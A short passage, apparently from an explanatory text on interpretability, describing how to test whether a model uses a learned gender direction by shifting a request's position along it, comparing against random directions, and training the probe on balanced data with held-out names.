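keeps everything from the first request except its position along $p$, which now matches the second. If the model's response shifts towards the one it gives for the woman's name, and shifts of the same size along random directions have no such effect, then the model uses this direction. If the response stays the same, the model may still be using gender information that lies elsewhere. The head should train on balanced data with held-out names, because a slanted direction would change evidence about the job along with gender.
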